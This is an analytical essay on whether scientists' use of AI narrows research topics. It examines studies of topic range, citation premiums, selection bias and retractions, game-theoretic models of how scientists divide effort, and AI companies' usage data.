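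They used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated AI papers were across journals and conferences, not topics. In every field AI papers became more evenly spread over these venues instead of staying confined to a few specialist journals. The change was rapid in the last decade of the data. Some of it comes from growth in the number of AI papers. In a field with 1,000 journals, 50 AI papers can appear in at most 50 of them, so the Gini coefficient cannot fall below 0.95 until there are more papers.

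Duede and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of each field's AI papers and of its other papers in each year, then measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. Similarity was high overall, at 0.94, but fell between 1985 and 2022 in all but four fields. It fell by almost 13 percent in environmental science and by 2 percent in biology. Over the same period, AI papers in most of the natural sciences became more similar to AI papers in computer science. Duede and colleagues compare this to oil and water, because AI work is spreading through the fields but not mixing with the rest of their research.

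This study does not show that AI papers are less varied than others, although Castro-Torres and colleagues cite it as evidence that they are. It measures the distance between two averages, which does not depend on how widely the papers are scattered around each one. AI papers in geology could drift away from the rest of geology while covering more topics every year. The drift fits the idea that AI papers in different fields share a vocabulary, since an average moves when the papers' wording changes, whether or not their subjects do.

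### What counts as an AI paper

Many of the AI papers in Hao and colleagues' collection used methods that are hardly in fashion, so the suspicion that scientists choose AI for visibility may fit those papers less well. Hao and colleagues searched the papers' abstracts for the names of techniques, and the 15 most common included support vector machines, which sort items into classes by drawing a boundary between them; principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few and dates from 1901; logistic regression; and linear discriminant analysis.

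Castro-Torres and colleagues count three of these 15 (principal component analysis, discriminant analysis and logistic regression) as ordinary statistical methods. A paper that names one of the three may also use a neural network, so we can't tell how many papers would change groups if the two teams used the same definition. But a chemist who ran a principal component analysis in 1995 was not doing it to gain visibility, and if such papers are also narrow, something other than fashion must be the cause. Neural networks and language models are more common in recent papers, so the repeat of the analysis from 2023 onward is more relevant to whether fashion narrows research than the result for the whole period.

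Both studies identify AI papers from titles or abstracts, which leave out much AI use. In the check on *PLOS One* articles, the gap was largest in the social sciences and humanities, where 11.2 percent of articles mentioned using AI in the full text and 2.4 percent did so in the abstract.

The missed papers can distort the comparison in two ways. They end up in the group of papers without AI, which makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. But authors probably mention AI in the abstract when it is the main point of the paper, and leave it out when it was one step in a study of something else. If so, the missed papers are less like other AI papers and closer to the rest of their fields, and finding them would make AI papers look more varied. Nobody has yet run the topic comparison on full texts, which would show which effect is stronger.

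Many scientists have used chatbots to write since late 2022, which further complicates the evidence. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compares papers written with a large language model with those written without one. The assisted papers each had fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts lay closer to the centres of those topics. This may only mean that chatbots steer authors toward the standard wording of their field. If scientists who use AI in their research are also more likely to write with a chatbot, their papers would look more similar on any text-based measure, even if their subjects had not changed. This could affect Hao and colleagues' results for 2023 onward, but not those for earlier decades.

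### A gap between groups is not a decline

The 4.63 percent in Hao and colleagues' study is a difference between two groups of papers, not a fall over time. They blur this in their abstract by writing that AI adoption "shrinks" the volume of topics scientists study, and press reports have followed them. Zou (2026), in *Study says AI narrows research focus*, reported that AI "leads to a collective narrowing" across the scientific community, and Physics World reported that it "collectively leads to a shrinking of research focus". Brown wrote more cautiously that the tools "may also be narrowing" the range of questions.

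Adding a narrow group of papers to a field does not remove any topics from it, so AI could shrink a field's range only by displacing other work. AI papers made up 0.75 percent of this collection, or seven or eight in a random sample of 1,000 natural-science papers. Even if each of them had replaced a paper on a neglected subject, the sample's range of topics would hardly have changed. The effect could be larger in recent years and in fields that use AI heavily, where the share is higher.

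Milojević's substitution test, which swaps papers from one group into a sample of ordinary ones, would help here. If swapping in AI papers widened the range of topics, it would mean that AI papers cover topics that other papers don't, even if they are close to one another. Neither Hao and colleagues nor Castro-Torres and colleagues report trying it.

Some evidence suggests that individual papers using AI are more novel. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers adopting AI score higher on two measures of novelty and receive more citations. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a similar result by Liu and colleagues from data ending in 2019. It suggests that AI can widen the search for ideas when it is part of the research method, but that AI writing tools make familiar wording easier to repeat.

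These findings are compatible with AI papers covering a narrower range of topics as a group. For example, one laboratory might train a neural network to recognise wheat blight from photographs, a second might do the same for wheat rust and a third for barley blight. Each paper would score well for novelty because nobody had combined that method and disease before, but the three would lie close together on any map of research topics.

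## What does a scholar gain from a fashionable method, and can the gain crowd people together?

Much of the career advantage of scientists who use AI probably comes from the kind of scientist who adopts it, rather than from what AI does for them. But under some conditions, even a small reward is enough to draw people away from other problems.

### How much AI users gain

Hao and colleagues compared 5.4 million researchers in the natural sciences. Those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, which helps to explain the 4.84-fold gap in their citations. The team also traced the careers of 2.3 million junior scientists, who had not yet been the last author of a paper, a position that usually goes to the project leader. Those who used AI took 7.33 years on average to become a last author, compared with 8.70 for the others.

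Comparisons like these suffer from selection bias, which arises when people who make a choice already differ from people who don't. In the career analysis, for example, Hao and colleagues sorted scientists by whether they had published any AI papers, so scientists who wrote more papers had more chances to be counted as AI users. Suppose 1 percent of papers use AI, at random. A scientist with five papers then has about a 5 percent chance of having at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 50 papers has about a 40 percent chance. The AI users would have far more papers and citations than everyone else, even though using AI had not increased either.

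The career figure has other problems. Hao and colleagues left out people who were still publishing after 2022 because their career outcomes were not yet known. Someone who started in 2015 could therefore be in the data only after becoming a leader or quitting within a few years, while someone who started in 1985 could have taken 20 years to do either. Most AI users probably started late, so they would seem to rise quickly whether or not AI helped them. AI papers also have fewer authors, 5.6 on average compared with 6.9, which gives each author a better chance of being listed last.

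To reduce selection bias, Hao and colleagues also compared 11,019 scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had received about as many citations in their first three years. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24.45 percent more citations a year than the others and publishing 9.61 percent more papers. Scientists who started using AI in their fifth year showed the same pattern.

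| AI users compared with non-users | All researchers | Similar early careers, in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 3.02 times as many | 1.10 times as many |
| Citations a year | 4.84 times as many | 1.24 times as many |

One column covers whole careers and the other a single year. Still, the contrast between them suggests that most of the raw gap had causes other than AI.

Even the smaller figures may be too high. Two young scientists can have equal citations in year three even though one has just joined a rich laboratory that happens to use AI, and the laboratory could explain some of that scientist's later advantage. The comparison group also contains only people who never used AI. Scientists who go on to publish a lot have more chances to try it, and trying it once removes them from the group, so the group probably includes too many people whose careers slowed. Hao and colleagues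 conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but they concede that they cannot fully establish the cause.

The figures may also be out of date. Anyone in their tenth year or later by 2025 had started by 2016, so those who took up AI in their third year did so by 2018. The reward could now be larger because AI is more fashionable, or smaller because many more people use it.

The citation advantage of AI papers is also uneven, with much of it at the top. Citations to the top 1 percent of AI papers exceed those to the top 1 percent of other papers by 152 percent, while the proportion of papers with fewer than three citations a year is only 2.5 percent lower for AI. A scholar who chooses AI therefore has a chance at a larger reward but little protection against writing a paper that nobody notices. The rewards also vary by region. AI users in North America and the Asia-Pacific region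 were less likely to leave academic publishing than non-users there, but this benefit was much weaker in Africa and South America.

### Early citations and retractions

The citation advantage of using AI appears soon after publication. Castro-Torres and colleagues counted citations in the first three years, allowing for the year, language and type of each work. In every field except education, more than half of the works using AI received at least one citation. In most fields, the share cited was more than 20 percentage points higher than for works whose abstracts describe no method. Energy research was an exception, because more than 60 percent of works were cited whatever the method. In all but four fields, works using AI were also more likely to receive seven or more citations.

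Castro-Torres and colleagues call this an "unwarranted citation premium" in their abstract, but their evidence does not show that it is unwarranted, because they did not measure the quality of the works.

AI papers can earn a citation premium without being better or more admired. Suppose every paper on a topic cites five papers from the year before. If the same number of papers appears every year, each receives five citations on average. If the number doubles every year, each receives ten, because there are twice as many papers to cite it. The use of AI has grown at least fourfold in nearly every field since 2005, so some of the premium may come from growth. Growth probably doesn't explain all of it, because Hao and colleagues found that papers without AI cite AI papers more often than other AI papers do. A scholar who only wants citations benefits from the premium whatever its source.

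AI papers are also more likely to be retracted, meaning that a journal withdraws them because of error or misconduct. Castro-Torres and colleagues found higher retraction rates for works using AI in every field of the social sciences and humanities. The widest gap was in education, at 12.3 retractions per 1,000 works. Works using AI also had higher rates in every field of the health sciences except veterinary research. The smallest gap among those fields was in dentistry, where journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 works using AI and 0.44 of every 1,000 others. But AI works had the highest rate in only six of ten fields in the life sciences and four of 17 in the physical sciences and engineering, where AI is most common.

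Well-cited papers may attract more scrutiny. Castro-Torres and colleagues repeated the comparison using only works with at least one citation, and the gaps were larger, so they doubt that visibility is the full explanation. The test is weak because papers with one citation and papers with 500 both qualify. Another possible explanation is paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated articles, which publishers may retract hundreds at a time. If the mills favour AI because it makes a dull paper look current, the retractions would themselves result from the visibility incentive. Whatever the explanation, a retraction risk of about one in 1,000 is unlikely to deter a dentist who is considering using AI.

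Scientists earn this reward by using AI as a research method, not by writing with a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that scientists who adopt large language models post between 24 and 89 percent more preprints, depending on their field and background. It also cites a finding that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped to produce it. Only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose such help. Chatbot users gain by writing more and have a reason not to disclose the chatbot's help, so they cannot be seeking visibility.

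### What grants can and can't show

Grants could steer scientists more strongly than citations do, since many projects cannot start without a grant. Hao and colleagues found that funders' priorities were almost unrelated to where scientists used AI, based on 31 million acknowledgements of funding from 32,437 agencies. For each topic, they calculated how much an AI paper's chance of having funding differed from the average, and compared this with how much researchers on the topic used AI.

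This test would not detect a general preference for AI. Suppose funders accept 30 percent of proposals that use AI and 20 percent of those that don't, whatever the topic. Every applicant then has a strong reason to add AI, but because the preference is the same for every topic, it cannot correlate with anything. Acknowledgements also come only from projects that won money and led to a paper, often years later, so they are weak evidence about the pressure that software engineering researchers described in the 2025 survey.

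Scientists may also lose funding as a group by using AI, even though it helps each of them individually. Castellacci and colleagues warn that if academics show that AI can do much of their work, governments may cut research budgets. They add that funders learn less about applicants' abilities from proposals written with AI.

### How credit spreads scientists out

Scientists who seek credit don't necessarily crowd together. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which is more likely to work, or guess at the structure by building models. If every chemist sensibly picks the better method, nobody builds models, and the community is stuck if crystallography fails.

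Kitcher then replaces these high-minded chemists with "ruthless egoists" who only want the prize for solving the problem. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With N chemists in all and n of them using crystallography, one of them will switch to model-building if

$$\frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} > \frac{p_1(n)}{n}$$

Here p₁(n) is the chance that crystallography succeeds with n people working on it, and p₂(n) is the same for models. Suppose there are 30 chemists, crystallography has a 60 percent chance, models have a 30 percent chance, and either method needs only a few people to reach nearly its full chance. If all 30 use crystallography, each has a 2 percent chance of the prize, and anyone who switches to models has a much better chance. People keep switching until 20 are on crystallography and ten are on models, when everyone has a 3 percent chance. Kitcher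 assumes that only one method can be right, so the two chances add up, and the community's chance of success rises from 60 to 90 percent.

But this breaks down when a method needs many people before it makes much progress. Suppose there are 100 chemists and the same two methods, but each method needs 25 people to reach its full chance of success. By one of Kitcher's formulas, a single chemist who leaves crystallography for models has about a 0.14 percent chance of the prize, compared with 0.6 percent for staying, so nobody leaves. If the head of a laboratory takes ten people along, each of them has a chance of about 1.1 percent, which is better than staying. Something similar could happen to crop scientists who have all turned to image recognition, since one person who goes back to digging up roots may achieve little even if 20 might achieve a lot.

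Credit for a scientific discovery goes mostly to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Strevens argues that this priority rule helps society by distributing effort well among competing research programmes. It draws most scientists to the most promising programme while giving some a reason to try the others.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, point out that Kitcher and Strevens assume everybody knows what everybody else is working on. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one that needed more people but was worth as much. They scattered the scientists over a map, where distance represented difficulty of communication, and varied how far each could see. With a range of 24 units, everyone could see everyone else. At 12 units or less, most scientists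 chose the easy project, although the best division had most of them on the harder one. Below seven units, nobody worked on the harder project. Scientists who can't see their competitors overestimate how much their own contribution will count.

They also argue that the priority rule would make this crowding worse. If so, the forces that are supposed to spread scientists out depend on scientists knowing who else is in the field, which is difficult when the number of AI papers is growing exponentially. Models of this kind also assume that credit follows a fixed rule. Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that this assumption leaves out important aspects of how communities assign credit and affects the conclusions. The weak gains of AI users in Africa and South America lend their argument some support, since scientists there may face a different choice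 from colleagues elsewhere.

### How large a bonus it takes

An example with two researchers shows the effect of a premium. Each has time for one of two problems, only one of which suits AI. Solving either is worth 100 to science, and every attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. If both researchers solve the same problem, they share the credit.

If two researchers choose different problems, each can expect 50 in credit, and the expected value to science is 100. If they choose the same problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent, so the expected value to science falls to 75. Each researcher's expected credit falls to 37.5, so neither has a reason to join the other.

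Now suppose that readers and employers give extra credit for solving the AI problem, although it is still worth only 100 to science. The researcher on the other problem expects 50 by staying and 37.5 percent of the AI problem's credit by moving. Moving pays once that credit exceeds 133, a bonus of more than a third. With a bonus of 40 percent, the possible outcomes are:

| | Researcher who starts on the AI problem | Researcher who starts on the other problem | Expected value to science |
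|---|---|---|---|
| They work on different problems | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| Both work on the AI problem | 52.5 | 52.5 | 75 |

The second researcher gains 2.5 by moving, while the first loses 17.5 and science loses 25.

The bonus that it takes depends on how hard the problems are. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the AI problem carries credit w, the second researcher moves when

$$p\,w\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right) > 100\,p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \frac{w}{100} > \frac{2}{2-p}$$

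For very hard problems, with a 10 percent chance of success, a bonus of just over 5 percent is enough to cause crowding. The crowding reduces the expected value to science by only 5 percent, because two people who will probably both fail rarely duplicate each other's success. For easy problems, with a 90 percent chance of success, crowding takes a bonus of 82 percent and reduces the expected value by 45 percent.

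The size of the real premium therefore matters a lot. If the bonus were 24 percent, as in the comparison of scientists with similar early careers, the two would crowd together only on problems with less than about a 39 percent chance of success, and science would lose at most a fifth of the value. If it were 99 percent, like the raw difference in citations per paper, they would crowd together on nearly everything, and science could lose almost half. These are toy figures, and a real field has many more people and problems, but they show why arguing from the raw gap is risky.

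A bonus for using a method is not necessarily a bonus for working on a particular problem. If AI worked equally well on both problems, work on either would earn the bonus, and each researcher would expect 70 by working separately and 52.5 by joining the other. They would stay apart, and both would use AI without changing their questions. The visibility incentive narrows the range of topics only if AI suits some questions better than others, or if scientists believe that it does.

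Extra credit can even improve the choice of problems. *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) models researchers who choose among problems of different importance and difficulty. In a small case of the model, suppose that solving one problem is worth 100 and solving the other 70, again with even odds. The second researcher expects 37.5 from the more important problem, even after sharing the credit, and 35 from the other, so both work on the first. The expected value to science is then 75, but it would be 85 if they worked on different problems. If the lesser problem carried a credit of 80, more than it is worth, the second researcher would switch to it and the expected value would rise to 85. Kleinberg and Oren prove that, in their model, some misallocation of credit can always lead self-interested researchers to the best arrangement.

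So an AI bonus could do good if it drew people to neglected problems, but it does harm when the problems that suit AI already have enough people working on them. Because the bonus is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires knowing how valuable the problems are.

### What holds people back

Most scientists do not drop their work whenever a better-rewarded problem comes along, because joining a race takes substantial resources and is easy to lose. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models this choice, building on economic work that includes Dasgupta and Maskin's 1987 model of problem choice. In the 2016 model, each scientist either continues ordinary work or pays a fixed cost, which represents learning new techniques and equipping a laboratory, to join a race in which only the winner is rewarded. A scientist's chance of winning equals their share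 of the skill and resources in the race.

In one of their examples, three linguists consider trying to decode some ancient symbols. Alice has ten units of skill and resources, Bob five and Carol four. The prize is worth 20, the ordinary work that the entrants neglect is worth 5 in total, and each must pay 4 to enter. A linguist's expected gain is then 15 times their share of the entrants' units, minus 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice expects to gain 6 and Bob 1. If Carol joined them, she would have 4 of the 19 units and expect to lose 0.84, so she does something else.

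If a ready-made AI tool cuts the entry cost from 4 to 3, Carol expects to gain 0.16 and joins. The linguists then decode the symbols about a fifth sooner on average, but Carol's other project has to wait. Nobody offered her more credit, so a method can crowd people together just by being easy to pick up.

Fear of losing the race discourages crowding. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) added to Kleinberg and Oren's model a penalty for being scooped, which happens when somebody else publishes the result first. In the original model, the best arrangement can be up to twice as valuable as the one that self-interested researchers choose. With the penalty, and researchers of equal ability, it was always less than 1.5 times as valuable. In the example of the two researchers, suppose that failing while the other succeeds feels like a loss of 20. That happens a quarter of the time when they share a problem,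 so the average loss is 5, and the bonus needed to bring them together rises from 33 to 47 percent. The fear affects only people who know they have competitors, and Muldoon and Weisberg think scientists often don't know this.

Crowding can also reduce the reward. Castellacci and colleagues describe a simulation of a surge in papers written with AI, in which early users gain but acceptance rates later fall for everyone, and junior staff at less prestigious universities suffer most.

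Researchers who move away from their earlier work also tend to face a pivot penalty, usually explained by the loss of expertise, contacts and reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds the penalty even among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little of any of these to lose. Applicants who wanted to change discipline were at a disadvantage, though a recommendation from somebody who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of it. Those who got in were less likely to graduate than students who had not changed discipline, and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

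Suppose that moving to the AI problem cuts the second researcher's chance of success from 50 to 40 percent. The bonus needed to make the move worthwhile then doubles, from one third to two thirds. A penalty of that size would keep many scientists on their own subjects. It also gives them a reason to apply AI to the questions they already study, or to find a collaborator who knows AI, before considering new questions.

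Over time, the pivot penalty can also keep researchers in a crowded topic. A plant scientist who has spent five years training neural networks on wheat leaves will have lost touch with the people who study roots. Hao and colleagues found that the citation advantage of nanotechnology papers eventually disappeared. If the same happened to AI papers, the plant scientist would lose the reward that drew them to wheat but still face a penalty for leaving.

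## Is it the reward or the data that steers the choice of topic?

Hao and colleagues compared 1,883 topics and found that scientists use AI more on topics where data seem plentiful, but hardly any more on topics that already drew many citations. This is the main evidence that data steer AI research more than fashion does. But the comparison would not detect a reward for using AI that was the same on every topic.

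For each topic, the researchers calculated the share of papers that used AI and correlated it with four other features. The first two were the average number of citations and the average disruption score of the topic's papers that did not use AI. A paper's disruption score is high when later papers cite it instead of the papers it built on. The third was the funding of the topic's AI papers. The fourth was the abundance of data, which they estimated by counting how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appeared in titles and abstracts.

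A correlation of 0 means two things have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations of AI use with citations, disruption and funding were weaker than 0.1 in every period. Its correlation with data was 0.24 from 1980 to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022, when deep learning dominated, and 0.43 from 2023, the period of generative AI.

The correlations suggest that data steers the choice of topic much more than reward does. If scholars were using AI to get noticed on popular subjects, they would use it most where ordinary papers draw the most citations, and they don't. If the availability of data were steering them, they would use AI most where they could find data to train it on, and this tendency might grow as models became larger and needed more data. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in another paper called *AI in Science*, likewise argue that AI tools bring different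 returns in biology, which is rich in data, and in physics, where anomalies are sparse.

Still, a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in AI use between topics, and one of 0.24 for about 6 percent. Most of the variation must come from something else or from data that the word count misses.

### What a comparison of topics can miss

Counting the word "data" in abstracts is a crude way to measure how much data is available. An abstract that mentions scarce data or includes the phrase "our data suggest" adds to the count, while one based on an archive of 200,000 photographs may mention only "images" and be missed.

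AI papers may also inflate the count, because their abstracts tend to describe the training data. If 30 percent of ordinary abstracts and 80 percent of AI abstracts contained one of the words, a topic without AI papers would score 30 percent and a topic where a fifth of the papers use AI would score 40 percent, even if both had the same data. Hao and colleagues left AI papers out when they calculated a topic's citations, but they do not mention leaving them out of the word count. AI papers are too rare to matter on most topics, but a few topics with very heavy AI use can have a large effect on a correlation. This effect would have grown as AI papers became more common, which could explain some of the rise from 0.24 to 0.43.

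Fashion can also influence which data researchers collect. For example, they may photograph wheat leaves because papers that train neural networks on photographs do well.

The correlation between how much data a topic has and its share of AI papers can fail to show the effect of rewards. Suppose AI papers make up 1, 2 and 6 percent of the total in three topics, ordered from least data to most. If AI becomes fashionable and every share doubles, to 2, 4 and 12 percent, the correlation stays exactly the same, because multiplying all the values by two does not affect it. Yet the topic with the most data has gained six points and the one with the least has gained one. Fashion could therefore determine how many scientists look for an AI project, while data determine which topic they find it in.

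The citation test has a related weakness, because it uses citations to papers without AI, while the suspected reward is the extra citations a paper gets for using AI. A closer test would calculate those extra citations for each topic and check whether scientists took up AI faster where there were more of them. Hao and colleagues do not report such a test.

The tendency of AI papers to gather on topics with a lot of data doesn't seem to fully explain why they cover a smaller range. The gap in knowledge extent remained when the researchers compared papers on topics with similar amounts of data. Either the word count is a poor measure of data or something besides data is narrowing AI research.

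One possible explanation for the choice of topic is that AI suits some questions better than others. Hao and colleagues think this plays no part, because papers that don't use AI cite AI papers more often than other AI papers do. But that finding is about who cites AI papers, so it cannot show whether AI works equally well on every subject. Some subjects are harder to collect data on. For example, a rotting root cannot be photographed through the soil.

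### Gems behind mountains

Information about past work can lead people to make the same choices even when nobody rewards them for following fashion. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, tested this with 180 people recruited in Vienna, who played an online game in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60 percent chance), a ruby (20 percent) or a diamond (20 percent). In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Players took turns to pick a mountain, saw every gem the group had found, and then picked again. If several players chose the same mountain, each received the gem's full value.

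In two thirds of the 720 rounds, the researchers revealed one gem to everybody at the start. When it was a diamond, everyone did well, and a topaz made no significant difference. When it was a ruby, the groups earned about 5 percent less than groups that had no information. The share of the other mountains they explored was 38.6 percentage points lower, and in rounds that contained a diamond they were 56 percent less likely to find it.

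The players' incentives explain why accurate information did harm. A player who takes the revealed ruby twice gets 12. A player who explores alone can expect 4 from the first pick and 7 from the second, which will be the diamond if the first pick found one and the ruby if not. That total of 11 is less than the ruby gives. If all five players explored, each could expect about 13, because they would probably find a diamond between them. But a player who kept the ruby while the other four explored could expect about 15, so each player would rather leave the exploring to the others.

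Competition weakened the effect. When a mountain could pay only three players, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, though it still cut exploration by about 20 percentage points. When a mountain could pay only one player, revealing a gem had no significant effect on any outcome. This matches Kitcher's example, in which chemists spread out because they had to share a prize. Science probably lies between these versions of the game, because scientists who come second still get some credit. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that follow-on projects receive about 79 percent as many citations as similar projects that came first.

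They also looked for the effect in the search for genes that cause disease. They classed genes as weak, medium or strong leads using DisGeNET, a database that scores the strength of the evidence linking each gene to each disease. Diseases whose best lead by 2000 was medium were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than diseases whose early leads were all weak. A medium lead delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. For example, a 1982 study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of one type of cholesterol. Researchers followed up that link and identified the real cause, a different gene called ABCA1, only in 1999. The early leads for Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, were weak, so researchers searched more widely and found the gene in 1991.

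Diseases with a medium lead might have been harder to solve for other reasons, so the researchers used the fact that scientists tend to study a gene early if mice have it too, because experiments on mice are cheaper. It is largely luck whether the genes a disease shares with mice are promising, and the result held when the comparison relied on that luck. The scores are still open to doubt because they rise with the number of supporting publications, so a gene can look like a stronger lead partly because many people have studied it.

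None of this involved AI. The players learned what a mountain was worth, whereas photographs of wheat blight make the disease easier to study without showing whether it matters. The two kinds of information could still have similar effects. Each laboratory's best choice can be a safe, good-enough project even when the laboratories would achieve more by spreading out, and a ready-made data set makes many middling projects safe.

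### Working to the AI

Scientists may also choose questions to match what a tool can do. Gans (2025) models this in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, adapting earlier work by Carnehl and Schneider. The model places all questions on a line, with similar answers close together. For example, if scientists know what 10 and 50 milligrams of a drug do, they can guess fairly well what 30 does, but much less well what 100 does.

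A scientist in the model can answer a question at some distance, d, beyond the last known answer. A longer step throws light on more of the line, but it leaves a wider gap in which people have to guess. Gans assumes that scientists are rewarded according to how much their discovery helps the people who use it. Without AI, that help is worth

$$V(d) = d - \frac{d^2}{6q}$$

for steps up to 3q, where q is the amount of uncertainty that users will tolerate before they prefer not to act. AI then enters as a tool for the users. It answers every question between two known points perfectly if they are no farther apart than its range, and is no help if they are. Within that range, the value of a step is simply d, because nobody has to guess any more.

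Let q be 10 and let research cost almost nothing. Without AI, the best step is 30, which is worth 15. What the scientist does when AI arrives depends on its range:

| Range of the AI | Value of a step that matches the range | Best step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30, ignoring the AI |
| 20 | 20 | 20, shorter than before |
| 40 | 40 | 40, longer than before |

Gans describes the middle case as scientists who "work to the AI", aiming for less ambitious discoveries that fit the tool. So a moderately capable AI can make research less novel, while a weak one changes nothing and a strong one makes research bolder. The middle case arises only when research is cheap enough. When it is expensive, scientists already take short steps, and AI either makes no difference or lengthens them.

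In the middle case, the shorter step is worth 20 to users instead of 15, so Gans regards the loss of novelty as a gain in efficiency. If AI does lead scientists to narrower questions, they could therefore have a good reason for the change. This model covers AI that helps people apply research. In another version, Gans adds AI that scientists use themselves, which draws them to established areas by making work there easier.

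The scientists in Gans's model don't care about fashion, but an observer would still see them choosing questions because of AI. As the range of AI grows, they move on to more distant questions, whereas scientists who want to be noticed would have no reason to move until attention shifted. The model has not been tested against data, and Gans's figures for drug trials are only illustrations.

It also rests on the assumption that AI can fill gaps between known answers but not go beyond them. That assumption fits a program that predicts protein structures from similar known ones, but it fits recent general models less well, at least in mathematics. *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (Axios, January 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-5.2 had gone beyond competition problems and was moving toward discovery.

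### The price of a new topic

Changing topics seems to be hard for scientists, so whatever draws them to a new one has to outweigh that difficulty. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, sets aside some grants for a particular disease, method or population. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) explains that funders have long assumed scientists will change course to win such grants. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' responses to these grants to estimate how much money it takes to get them to switch topics.

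Myers found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topic. The 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, a small difference in practice, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published version also reports large switching costs, though it suggests that the extra expense may pay for itself because targeted grants attract more productive scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*, scientists responded much more to calls for research that closely matched what they were already doing.

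If a small change of direction costs $1 million a year, extra citations alone probably won't move many established scientists far. Myers measured responses to money, which are hard to compare directly with responses to citations, since citations may lead to money later. But the finding, like the pivot penalty, suggests that most scientists who want the rewards of AI will apply it to the subject they already study. It also suggests how data could influence the choice of topic, since a ready-made data set removes some of the work of changing subject.

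People who have yet to choose a topic have less to give up, so a field can shift without any of its current members switching topics. If 5 percent of a field's scientists retire each year and half of their replacements choose a new topic that suits AI, a quarter of the field will be working on that topic after ten years, even though none of the older scientists has moved. McGreivy turned to machine learning in the second year of a doctorate, when a visibility incentive might have the most effect. Myers's estimate covers scientists already applying for NIH grants, so it has little bearing on students.

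### What scientists do with AI, and why

In 2026, three AI companies published findings from their records of how scientists use their tools. Codreanu and colleagues analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a survey of scientists and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Scientists used language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions in their own domain. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI speeds up thinking and computing more than experiments.

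OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) counted nearly 1.3 million people a week discussing advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT. They sent about 8.4 million messages a week, up 47 percent over 2025. Axios reported that most scientists and engineers used it for writing and communication, and that the smallest share used it for analysis and calculation. Help with writing gives scientists little reason to change topic.

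According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for academic researchers*, the top 20 percent of AI users in each field asked for work that would take four hours or more in nearly 7 percent of their requests, compared with 3.5 percent for other researchers. OpenAI calls this more ambitious work, but the figures measure only how long the tasks take. Cleaning a large set of wheat photographs might take a week and raise no new question.

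The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, came closest to addressing where scientists apply AI. Its report covers 207,049 research sessions, 78,135 of them on the company's coding tool. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), use across fields and tasks followed a measure of what AI should be able to do, but did not match the problems scientists ranked as hardest. This is consistent with both Gans's idea that scientists fit their work to the AI and the streetlight account.

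A scientist can use AI on the easy parts of a hard problem. Someone who spends years digging up cassava roots may ask Claude only to tidy the field records. That session would count as using AI where it already performs well, although the research question had not changed. AI companies' usage records show which tasks people hand over, but not which projects they would have chosen without AI or what they hoped to gain. The companies also stand to gain if scientists seem to use their products widely, and each sees only its own customers.

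Surveys can get closer to how scientists choose topics. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports a survey in which language models proposed hypotheses based on scientists' own recent papers and the scientists rated them. The 5,259 people with usable answers scored each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it was true, and their willingness to pursue it. Probability had the strongest link with willingness, with a coefficient of 0.31 compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated these as less novel.

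This suggests that scientists are cautious and like to stay near what they know, which agrees with Myers. Such caution would favour data-rich topics, where a project is more likely to produce a result. It might also help explain why the scientists in Google's survey reported a tilt toward safer questions. But the researchers did not ask whether a hypothesis would attract citations or grants, so we can't tell from the survey how much visibility matters compared with other factors. Saying one would pursue an idea is also much easier than spending two years on it.

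In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists about how they used AI coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, and what they expected from wider use. The survey is the first stage of a study that also gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code. The experiment is meant to measure productivity, but it could also show whether the tool changes people's topics, since chance, rather than a wish to be noticed, would decide who got it. Anthropic has not yet published the experiment's results.

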